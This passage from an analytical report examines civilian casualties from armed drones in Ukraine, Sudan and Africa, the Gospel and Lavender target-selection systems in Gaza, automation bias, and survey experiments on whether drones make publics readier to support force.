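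The long-range category combines drones with ballistic and cruise missiles, which Russia often launches in the same attack, so the drones' share of casualties is hard to determine. Drones of all kinds could have caused between 19 and 74 percent of October's casualties, depending on how many of the long-range casualties came from missiles. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Three days of daylight drones* that UN monitors ranked the daytime drone strikes on Kyiv in early December among the most intense since 2022.

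Long-range drones also provide little evidence on whether a better view of the target protects civilians, since most of them fly to coordinates entered before launch. Short-range drones have a person watching during the flight.

### People on the operator's screen

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) found that the added precision of short-range drones had not given civilians more protection, although the argument that an attacker who sees better will spare civilians ought to apply to these weapons. The operator watches live video from kilometres away, can hit one moving car, and risks only a cheap machine by waiting. HRMMU documented at least 237 attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses. At least 83 more people died on foot, on bicycles or on mopeds, in circumstances where the operator should have been able to see that they were civilians. On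 8 October 2024 a 68-year-old man in Antonivka, near Kherson, noticed a drone following his car. He stopped, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and put up his hands. The operator dropped a munition on him, and he survived with injuries.

The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine went further than HRMMU on intent. For *They are hunting us* (2025), it interviewed 91 people from the Kherson area and examined more than 300 videos from the drones' cameras that Russian Telegram channels had published. It worked out where 124 of the videos were filmed and traced some of the victims. The Commission found that in hundreds of recordings, the operators had a good view of people who were visibly civilian and attacked them anyway. The channels also posted a map of a "red zone" and warned that any movement inside it was a target. The Commission concluded that Russian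 forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, and that their main purpose was to spread terror. Its September 2025 update, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, describes similar attacks along 300 kilometres of the Dnipro river.

The attackers' supporters chose which videos to publish, so the videos cannot show how often an operator saw someone and chose not to attack. HRMMU is more cautious than the Commission. It calls the attacks in some areas "consistent with a policy" of hitting any person or vehicle, and says it could not verify who ran the channels. Both sides deny targeting civilians. Some operators may have been unsure whether a target was civilian, because soldiers on both sides drive cars that look civilian and Russian soldiers have worn civilian clothes. The law requires attackers to hold fire when in doubt. Doubt about cars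 also cannot explain the attacks on marked ambulances, or why one operator dropped a second munition on a couple in their sixties who were already lying wounded in a hayfield.

Men made up about two thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in Kherson region. HRMMU suggests that operators may assume men are soldiers without checking. Another possible reason is that men drive and work outdoors more, but shells hit people outdoors too. If HRMMU is right, the drone's camera protects civilians whom the operator does not take for possible soldiers, but it protects civilian men much less.

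Arkin argued that soldiers kill civilians partly out of fear, and that a machine with nothing to lose could wait before firing. The drone operators attacking Kherson are safe across a river and do wait, but they use the time to chase civilians. Neither fear nor the errors made from a distance that Shaw described can explain these killings. Drones gave their operators a choice about whom to attack that gunners never had, and the effect on civilians depended on what the operators wanted or were ordered to do.

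During a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky in October 2026, HRMMU documented no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, only from mines. Both armies still had their drones, so this also suggests that civilian deaths depend on how armies use them. But a ceasefire stops lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, so it can't show how many civilians would die if operators kept fighting and followed the law.

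### Seven deaths in 3,300 attacks

In August 2024 the governor of Kherson region said that Russian drones had attacked it about 3,300 times in thirty days, killing seven people and injuring 112, a rate of one death for every 470 attacks. American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed about one civilian for every 22 in 2015, the year with their lowest rate. The Russian rate was about a twentieth of the American one, even though UN investigators call the Russian campaign a crime against humanity.

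The comparison is unfair because an American missile is far more powerful than a grenade, and many of the 3,300 drones may have missed or hit empty vehicles and buildings. Deaths per strike fall as strikes become smaller and cheaper, so a low rate does not mean that people living under 110 attacks a day, most of which fail, are safer.

The casualty count also leaves out much of the harm. Drone attacks on bread lorries stopped deliveries to some villages, and drones kept ambulances from reaching the wounded. Thousands of people fled, and many of those who stayed were old. People over 60 are a quarter of the population but made up more than 45 percent of the civilians killed in front-line areas in 2025, according to HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026).

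### The Russian side of the front

Up to April 2025, HRMMU verified that short-range drones had killed 61 people and injured 282 in territory under Russian occupation, 11 percent of all the short-range drone casualties it verified. Most were in Donetsk region, especially in the cities of Horlivka and Donetsk. Drones there also hit cars, buses and ambulances that showed no sign of military use. HRMMU could study what Russian operators saw because Russian channels published the footage, but nobody had published footage from Ukrainian drones over the occupied areas. The Commission of Inquiry examined Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region but could not corroborate them because the Russian authorities did not cooperate. The evidence of intent is much stronger against Russia, partly because investigators had video only from Russian drones.

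The totals have the same weakness. In October 2026 HRMMU verified 12 civilian deaths in occupied territory, about 3 percent of the month's total. Russian officials' statements about individual incidents that month add up to at least 90 deaths there and 59 in Russia. If all of these people were civilians killed by Ukrainian weapons, occupied territory and Russia together would account for 29 percent of October's civilian deaths. HRMMU has not been able to verify the vast majority of these reports, and Russian officials do not consistently say which weapon was involved.

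Some large incidents are better established. UN News' *Ukraine civilian casualty toll in May highest in four years* (2026) reports that HRMMU verified 21 civilian deaths at an educational complex in occupied Starobilsk in May. Russian authorities reported 250 civilians killed in Russia itself in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 253 they reported for all of 2025.

HRMMU verified fewer casualties in occupied territory in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The drop may be real, but Frontliner notes that public information from these areas is growing scarcer, which would lower the count even if casualties had not fallen. UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that residents of occupied Oleshky described frequent drone attacks, mined roads and food shortages, and that many could not leave.

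### Sudan

In Sudan, the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths from January to October 2026 and attributed over 1,630 (73 percent) to drone strikes (allAfrica, *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes*, 2026). Both sides fly large, long-range drones as well as small ones, and the count of drone deaths does not distinguish between them.

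OHCHR counted at least 39 drone strikes on markets and at least 16 on health facilities in the first half of the year. At least 20 more strikes hit civilian vehicles, and 17 hit fuel depots or tankers. More than two thirds of the civilian casualties were in the Kordofan region. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* cites reports that drone attacks attributed to the army killed at least 152 civilians in West Kordofan in March, including at least 50 at a market and hospital in the town of Al-Muglad. In just over two weeks from 20 October, 29 strikes attributed to the RSF hit power and fuel sites in 11 states. The blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies far from any front line. Any resulting deaths would be indirect and are not included in the count.

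Drone strikes in Sudan have become more frequent and deadlier. ABC News' *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months* (2026) cites the conflict monitor ACLED, which counted 2,670 people, including fighters, killed by drones in 2025. Deaths rose by 600 percent while attacks rose by 81 percent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. Heavier weapons, more crowded targets and better reporting could each have contributed.

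The UN's totals do not show that drones have made the war in Sudan deadlier for civilians overall. OHCHR (2025) documented at least 3,384 civilian deaths in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, when drones caused more than 80 percent of the deaths, OHCHR documented 1,390. The earlier period included ground assaults in Darfur, such as the RSF's attack on the Zamzam camp for displaced people, where fighters killed hundreds at close range.

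Incomplete reporting may account for part of the fall. OHCHR monitors Sudan mostly through remote interviews, and for its 2025 report it made only three visits, to refugees in Chad and people in the Abyei area. News of a drone strike on a busy market usually gets out within hours. Killings in a town that the RSF has cut off may take months to come to light, and some never will. These gaps would make the 2026 total too low and the drones' share of it too high.

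Sudan also offers a small test of the idea that machines prolong wars. In May, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that drones could keep the fighting going through the rainy season, which has usually slowed ground combat, as Shafaq News' *UN* (2026) reports. Drones killed about 185 civilians a month in the first half of the year and close to 520 in the four months from July to October. allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026) reports at least 306 deaths in the first three weeks of October alone. If all were civilians, drones killed only about 70 a month from July to September. The drone war seems to have slowed but not stopped during the rains and then surged again, so Türk's warning was at most half right.

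### Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Nigeria

Several African governments have bought medium-sized armed drones, often from Turkey or China, to fight rebels at home. In January 2022 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, killed more than 50 civilians. Human Rights Watch found that three drone strikes by Burkina Faso's armed forces between August and November 2023, on two crowded markets and a funeral, killed at least 60 civilians. The government said it had been attacking Islamist fighters. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone hit a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri and killed at least 85 people. The army admitted that it had mistaken them for militants.

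These five strikes killed about 40 civilians each, while a short-range drone in Ukraine rarely kills more than one or two. Medium-sized drones carry missiles, and these missiles landed in crowds. Forty is not a reliable average for such strikes, because investigators go where many people have died and the three governments do not publish a full record of their strikes.

The mistake at Tudun Biri resembles the American attack on the wedding party at Deh Bala. After such attacks, pressure from journalists, courts and allies eventually led the American military to study its errors and change its guidance. Burkina Faso's military rulers, who can use the same type of weapon, have expelled foreign reporters and forcibly conscripted critics, so they have much less reason to learn from their mistakes.

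### Which weapons the drones replaced

HRMMU's figures for 2024 and 2025 allow a rough check of how much of this harm other weapons would have caused in Ukraine anyway. If short-range drones had only replaced shells and bombs, casualties from other weapons should have fallen by about as much as drone casualties rose.

| Civilian casualties in Ukraine | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 1,754 | 3,865 | +2,111 |
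| Long-range missiles and drones | 3,100 | 5,125 | +2,025 |
| All other weapons | 6,372 | 5,666 | −706 |
| Total | 11,226 | 14,656 | +3,430 |

The fall in the third row is a third the size of the rise in the first. For deaths alone the share is smaller, since short-range drones killed 351 more people and other weapons killed 76 fewer. Most of the harm from short-range drones therefore appears to have added to the harm from other weapons rather than replacing it.

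The table supports only a rough judgement that drones did not fully replace other weapons, because two other changes affected casualties in 2025 and nobody can say by how much. Russia was pushing harder to take territory, and without drones it would probably have fired more shells and dropped more bombs on front-line towns. The third row would then have risen, so drones may have replaced more than the table suggests. Families were also leaving the front line, which should have reduced casualties from every weapon.

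The way people died in Kherson supports that judgement. Russian artillery could already reach the city from across the river, but a gunner can't follow a cyclist home or drop a charge through the roof vent of a moving bus. More shelling would have killed different people, perhaps more per round, but it would not have put people at risk of being individually targeted on every trip to the shops.

In Sudan, whether drones replaced other attacks or added to them probably depends on the side. The army already had bombers and used them on towns, so its drones may have replaced some of its bombing raids. The RSF had no comparable air force and could hardly have struck power stations and fuel depots in 11 states without drones, so those attacks are additional harm.

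On 25 February 2024, soldiers in Burkina Faso killed at least 223 civilians in two villages, according to Human Rights Watch, nearly four times as many as died in the three drone strikes of 2023. Using a drone instead of such a raid would save lives even if it were used carelessly, but a drone strike on a market the army would otherwise have left alone would add to the dead. The same army may do both in the same year.

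Civilian deaths can rise without civilians making up a larger share of the dead. In Ukraine, civilian deaths have clearly risen, but they are a small share of the total. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) gives almost 18,000 verified civilian deaths since February 2022, about 3 percent of all the dead if soldiers' deaths are near the lower estimates for both armies. Even if three times as many civilians had died, the share would stay below 10 percent. It has probably not grown much either, because drones have been killing more soldiers too. In Sudan, documented civilian deaths fell between 2025 and 2026, and the civilian share is unknown because neither side publishes credible figures for its own dead.

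## Civilian deaths where software helps choose targets

A drone operator searching Kherson for targets has to watch a screen, while target-selection software can propose hundreds of targets a day. This changes an air campaign even if a person still approves every attack. Analysts working by hand take so long to establish who someone is and where he lives that an air force can run out of targets. Software removes that limit, and the human check becomes the slowest step. The army can then leave targets waiting or check each one less thoroughly. Even if it keeps checking well, more targets will usually mean more attacks, so total deaths can rise without any loss of accuracy.

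Gaza is the best-documented case. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year there. A system called Gospel, which the military first used in May 2021, produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, and that the military said it used Gospel to select many of them. The strikes averaged about 360 targets a day, excluding a week-long truce.

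### Gospel and Lavender

Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Their first investigation, by Yuval Abraham in November 2023, covered Gospel, which proposes as targets buildings that the Israeli army says militants use. It attributed the destruction to the software together with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian deaths. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, accepts that the army was using Gospel.

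A second investigation, Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published in April 2024, describes software that proposes people as targets. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the whole list after a manual check of several hundred names found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas.

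An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed, and the true number could be higher. Hamas also governed Gaza, so someone affiliated with it may not be a fighter. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. The 10 percent also describes only one sample at one cut-off score. When the list yielded too few targets, officers lowered the cut-off, and at times the software then picked out police officers and civil defence staff.

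Small changes in the cut-off matter because most people are not fighters. Suppose software rates a million adults, 40,000 of them fighters, and lists 80 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. The list then holds 32,000 fighters and 9,600 non-fighters, who make up 23 percent of it. To cut that share to 10 percent while still listing 80 percent of the fighters, the software would have to list fewer than four in every 1,000 non-fighters.

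One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the voice on the phone was a man's. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had made a mistake. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had listed wrongly. The officer said most of its errors involved fighters who had given their phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

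One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each check took an hour, 300 analysts working 12 hours a day would have needed about ten days. Proving that someone was a fighter could take much longer than an hour, but it seems the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name without doing a full investigation.

### The military's denial

In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify every target, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024)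 points out that the IDF does not appear to deny producing targets on a large scale.

Later reporting suggests that both accounts could be partly right, since an army can require analysts to check each name and still have units that ignore the rule. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including one code-named Lavender. Some officers confirmed a target only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three said that in other units a name in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

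*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully test claims about these systems without access to them.

### Software, rules and homes

The army, not the software, decided how many bystanders could die with a target and where to attack him. Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk killing five civilians and only rarely ten or more. Abraham's sources gave a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and said the army had accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. General Peter Gersten said the figure for a low-level commander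 was typically zero in the American-led campaign against Islamic State.

The army also chose to attack suspects at home. Officers told Abraham that this was easier, because they could link everyone in Gaza to a house, and a program called Where's Daddy? alerted them when a listed man came home. The army usually struck at night, when his family was there too.

An invented example shows how the three causes combine. Software lists 100 men as targets, 10 of them wrongly. The army bombs each man at home, where 10 civilians live with him, and everyone in the house dies. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing.

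| Change | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 1,010 |
| The list has no wrong names, so there are 90 strikes | 900 |
| Analysts working by hand find only 10 men, all of them fighters | 100 |
| The army attacks the men outdoors, with one bystander each | 110 |
| Officers may not risk more than five civilians per strike | 0 |

Misidentification accounts for 110 of the deaths, about one in nine. Nearly all the rest are relatives of men whom the software identified correctly, so the error rate is a poor guide to how many civilians will die. But the software also allowed the army to attack 100 men instead of 10. These causes multiply one another, so there is no single correct way to divide the deaths between them.

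One case comes close to showing what happens when only the rules for strikes change. In August 2014 the Israeli military targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers phoned neighbours to warn them, then dropped a small projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 the military attacked him again, without warning, at his siblings' home. According to Kingsley, the one-ton bomb killed him, 20 members of his family and at least one neighbour. The army had known who he was for nine years, so it did not need Lavender to identify him. By Abraham's account, officers also did not yet have permission to adopt Lavender's whole list. One case cannot show how typical this contrast was, and the 2014 warnings also let al-Najjar escape.

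The best evidence that software mattered is that the army had used up many of its other targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force went through much of its list of vetted targets within days. Permission to attack every low-ranking fighter would have had much less effect if analysts had been unable to find those fighters, and people could not have followed so many phone calls by hand.

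Commanders were also demanding more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number each day. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 names to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Abraham's sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. One said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, the bombing was ending at about the time the army approved Lavender's list, and Lavender can explain fewer of the deaths than the investigation suggests. Another said the generous limits on civilian deaths applied for most of the time he served.

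The army later tightened its rules but kept its targeting software. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat. The army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. Palestinian deaths averaged about 7,500 a month in the first two months of the war and about 2,400 a month over the following year. Stricter rules probably explain part of the decline, but people had also become harder to track because the bombing had destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced most residents.

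### Estimating who was at home

Even the limit of 20 civilians was weaker than it sounds, because it applied to an estimate. Kingsley says the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then typically assumed that the residents of a building had left at the same rate as their neighbours.

On 16 November 2023 a strike hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Because most of the neighbourhood had left, the formula for estimating occupants would have given only a handful of people in the house. But relatives had moved in, so 52 people were there, and at least 42 died. The strike could therefore have passed the check easily, even though it killed more than twice the permitted number.

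Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough estimates. Officers had little chance to discover these faults because the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is a version of Arkin's argument for robots. Another thought the policy on civilian deaths was partly revenge. If both were right, the software kept anger out of the choice of whom to target, but anger still influenced how many bystanders the army was willing to kill.

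### The military's own list of dead fighters

The evidence on civilian deaths comes from totals for the whole war. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and *The Guardian*, used a classified military database that named 47,653 members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry, whose figures do not distinguish civilians from fighters, had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Subtracting the 8,900 fighters leaves 83 percent of the dead as civilians.

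Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in 2024 that about one civilian had died for every fighter. At that ratio, about 26,500 of the 53,000 dead would have been fighters, three times as many as the database recorded. The highest figure from military sources that +972 Magazine found was 23,000 fighters, which would make the civilian share 57 percent.

The calculation counts everyone who is not on the list as a civilian. The magazine's intelligence sources said the list leaves out fighters whom nobody could identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the list omits as many fighters as it includes, the civilian share would be 66 percent. But the health ministry may have missed tens of thousands of deaths, and if nearly all of those people were civilians, the share would be above 83 percent.

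The military confirmed that the database exists and did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without giving others. Its earlier, higher counts came largely from commanders' reports. One battalion killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, although one of its officers said all but two had been unarmed.

Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program said that in its data since 1989, only the genocides in Rwanda and Srebrenica and the siege of Mariupol had a higher civilian share of deaths than Gaza. None of those killings required target-selection software. The figure for Gaza also includes deaths from shelling and ground fighting, so it does not measure the civilian share of deaths in software-aided strikes.

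### Why people accept a machine's suggestion

Experiments have found that people defer to machines even when they could catch the mistake. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students in a simulated cockpit a computer aid that was usually right. Those students missed about 41 percent of the problems the aid failed to point out, while students without an aid missed about 3 percent of the same problems. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their other instruments were correct.

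In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the people who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore leave an officer more likely to over-rely on it than no training would. The study did not, however, test soldiers making decisions that could kill people.

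Automation bias only partly explains the 20-second checks in Gaza. Abraham's sources knew that about one name in ten was wrong and said the army did not require them to look further. Better training would help an officer who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one who doubts a name and has no time or instruction to investigate it.

### Software that looks for civilians

Militaries could also use software to stop attacks. Larry Lewis's research on Afghanistan traced most civilian casualty incidents to misidentification. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (CNA, 2022), which he wrote with Andrew Ilachinski, proposes tools that warn a crew when civilians enter the area after the last check, detect when the crew may have started following the wrong vehicle, and recognise protected symbols such as the red cross.

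An army that used software to warn of unnoticed civilians would have to accept some false alarms. Suppose a warning tool reviews 1,000 planned strikes, 100 of which would hit unnoticed civilians. If the tool catches 80 percent of these and wrongly stops 10 percent of the others, it prevents 80 harmful strikes and holds up 90 sound ones. A commander who can wait may find this worthwhile, but one under pressure to attack more will be tempted to switch the tool off. The tool, like a second human reviewer, also adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the software that proposed the target.

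The Israeli military had much of the data for such a tool. Some officers tried to trace the phones of a building's other known residents before a strike, which could take more than an hour by hand. Software might have done this for every building, though it would not have worked when the phone network was down. In late 2023, air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments that Kingsley cites, little changed for at least several weeks.

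### Iran and the UN talks

On the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, American forces using Maven struck nearly three times as many targets as were struck on an average day in Gaza in late 2023. The Pentagon keeps Maven's part in each strike secret, so civilian deaths with and without the software can't be compared. Lavender's reported error rate can't be applied to Maven, because Lavender scored people and Maven detects objects such as vehicles.

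UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

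## Whether lower risk to soldiers makes publics and leaders readier to fight

Target-selection software lets an army attack more often during a war. Singer feared that drones also make governments readier to use force in the first place, because leaders no longer lose public support over dead soldiers. For that to happen, voters must turn against wars in which soldiers die, expect drones to prevent those deaths, and support more uses of force as a result. Leaders must then act on that support. Polls and survey experiments can test how voters react. The evidence on leaders consists of a few decisions, each with several possible explanations.

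### Soldiers' deaths and support for war

John Mueller, an American political scientist, compared opinion polls with casualty figures from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time the number of American casualties grew tenfold. Support therefore fell as much between 100 and 1,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000. On this pattern, keeping casualties to 40,000 instead of 50,000 preserves only about one and a half points of support, while a government that has no casualties avoids the steepest part of the fall.

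*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews later research that doubted voters judge a war only by its death toll. The usual example of casualty aversion is the American withdrawal from Somalia, but the sociologist James Burk found that support for the mission had dropped before the battle in Mogadishu. He also found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of a Marine barracks there. During the Iraq war, some people wanted to keep fighting so that soldiers' deaths would not be in vain.

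Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that casualties reduced American support for the Iraq war, but that people cared more about whether the United States would succeed and whether the war was right. Those who saw Iraq as the central front in the war on terror were 10 percent more likely to accept 1,500 American casualties than those who saw it as a distraction. Even if drones prevent such casualties, people still need a reason to support a war.

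Politicians may fear casualties more than voters do. Gelpi and his co-authors write that policymakers widely believe the public won't tolerate losses, and researchers who interviewed senior officials repeatedly heard about the wish to avoid them. Drones would give a president who overestimates the public's aversion to casualties more freedom to use force than the polls suggest. Events can reinforce the belief. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days, and his rescue became a major media event. A Predator shot down over Bosnia that August got much less attention.

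### Voters who pay little for war

Kant expected citizens to resist war because they would have to fight it and pay for it. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that voters in a rich democracy may do little of either. An army that relies on expensive weapons instead of large numbers of soldiers risks fewer of its soldiers' lives but needs more tax money, and the wealthy pay a larger share of taxes. The typical voter then gets the full benefit of a war while paying less than an equal share of its cost. Caverley expects such voters to back a larger arsenal, a more aggressive foreign policy and even wars with poor prospects.

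Suppose a country has 100 voters, and a war would cost 100,000 and bring each voter a benefit worth 600. The benefits total only 60,000, so the war is not worth its cost. If the voters share the cost equally, each bears 1,000 and all 100 oppose the war. Suppose instead that the country fights with machines funded by taxes, and the richest ten voters pay 60 percent of those taxes. Each of the other 90 pays about 444, gains 600 and votes for the war.

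Caverley's argument differs from the complaint that drones hide the reality of war from the public, because nobody in this example is ignorant or misled. He argues that in Vietnam the Johnson administration relied on firepower against guerrillas, even though it suited the war badly, because a war with more infantry would have cost the average voter more. By this argument, any weapon that replaces soldiers with money should have the same effect, not only drones.

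The United States has paid for much of its recent fighting by borrowing, so few voters could connect a war with their own tax bill. It also ended conscription in 1973, long before it armed drones, so most voters no longer faced any prospect of fighting. Drones reduced the danger for a small group of volunteers, which may matter little to voters who think only about how a war affects them personally. Caverley's mechanism may explain much of the general readiness to use force, and drones may add little to it.

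### Drones, jets and paratroopers

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones raise support for an attack. They had a representative sample of 1,000 American adults read a fictional news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. The researchers randomly varied whether the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and each person rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,202 people recruited online.

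Many people backed the attack whatever the weapon. In both the representative and online samples, support for using drones was not reliably higher than for crewed aircraft, but it was higher than for paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the highest rating were 28 percent lower among people who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If 40 percent of those who read about drones had given that rating, about 32 percent of those who read about paratroopers would have. In the online sample, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower.

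People seem to prefer drones to ground troops because they expect less danger to soldiers. Those who read about paratroopers expected more American casualties, but their estimates of civilian deaths and of the chance of success were about the same as everyone else's. The difference in expected American casualties is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drone story stated that no American personnel would be at risk. In another experiment, which left out that information, people compared pairs of attack plans and again preferred drones to ground troops, but again showed no reliable preference for drones over crewed aircraft.

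In that second experiment, switching from drones to ground troops made about as much difference as changing the goal from fighting terrorism to restraining a hostile state. The chance of success and a high risk to civilians both mattered more. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip the balance only when opinion is closely divided. More than 70 percent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so President Bush did not need drones to win the public over.

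The effect was larger for wars that people cared less about. Another experiment combined the three types of attack with four goals, and about 300 people read each of the 12 stories. Using ground troops instead of drones lowered approval by 15 to 20 percentage points when the goal was to stop atrocities, protect oil shipping or save a friendly government. The drop was about half as large for an attack on terrorists, and ground troops sent against terrorists still won more support than drones did for any other goal. This supports the worry that machines mainly add wars for which leaders would not have risked their own soldiers. The result for atrocities also supports Wood's hope that machines would make rescues easier.

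Walsh and Schulzke then asked whether drones make people careless about peaceful alternatives. Participants read a story in which American forces planned to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge. Half were told that other options, such as sending weapons, would probably work, and the other half that they probably would not. Good alternatives cut support for the attack by 10 to 20 points, roughly as much for drones as for ground troops. People therefore still prefer to avoid an unnecessary strike even when drones lower the risk to soldiers. But the experiment measures only how people respond when someone tells them about an alternative, and a government that wants to strike has little reason to tell them.

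*Prone to Drone*, from Purdue University, also reports experiments in which people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were readier to support force. A replication, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), casts doubt on whether lower risk was the cause. People who read that leaders have chosen drones may guess that the place is too dangerous for troops, and so may be judging a different situation from people who read about paratroopers. In the replication's three new surveys, respondents read that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops, and support was then no different for the two.

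If that result is right, the saving in soldiers' lives may add little support by itself, but drones could still make a political difference. Presidents choose weapons for reasons other than the weather, and voters can draw conclusions from the choice. For example, voters who see paratroopers as a sign of a long commitment may prefer drones even if they are not thinking about casualties.

### When the drone kills civilians

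Precision raises both support for a strike and expectations of it. Walsh and Schulzke described a planned attack on insurgents in four ways. Each description gave the civilian share of deaths in similar past attacks, which was the same for a drone attack and a precise attack by crewed aircraft, and much higher for two versions of high-altitude bombing. Everyone then learned of the same outcome, in which the attack killed the insurgents and some civilians, so any difference in reactions came from the descriptions.

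| | Drone, 3% civilians | Crewed aircraft, 3% | High-altitude bombing, 35% | High-altitude bombing, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval of the plan beforehand (1–4) | 2.36 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Change in satisfaction after the deaths | −0.63 | −0.59 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Average compensation favoured for a victim's family | about $30,300 | about $26,600 | about $27,700 | about $27,300 |

The dollar amounts are converted from average answers on a nine-step scale. People liked the two precise attacks more beforehand and were more disappointed afterwards. They liked the crewed version as much as the drone, which suggests that the support came from precision rather than the lack of a crew. The lack of a crew affected only compensation, with people favouring about $3,700 more for the victims of a drone. Walsh and Schulzke think concern for civilians weakens once American crews face even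 a slight risk.

Another experiment described only drone strikes. Support fell when the military could not be sure that everyone it hit would be a fighter, and it fell more than when the insurgents posed no direct threat to the United States. Support also fell when people were told clearly that the strikes would break international law. Telling them that the strikes might break it, which is closer to what people usually read in the news, had no consistent effect.

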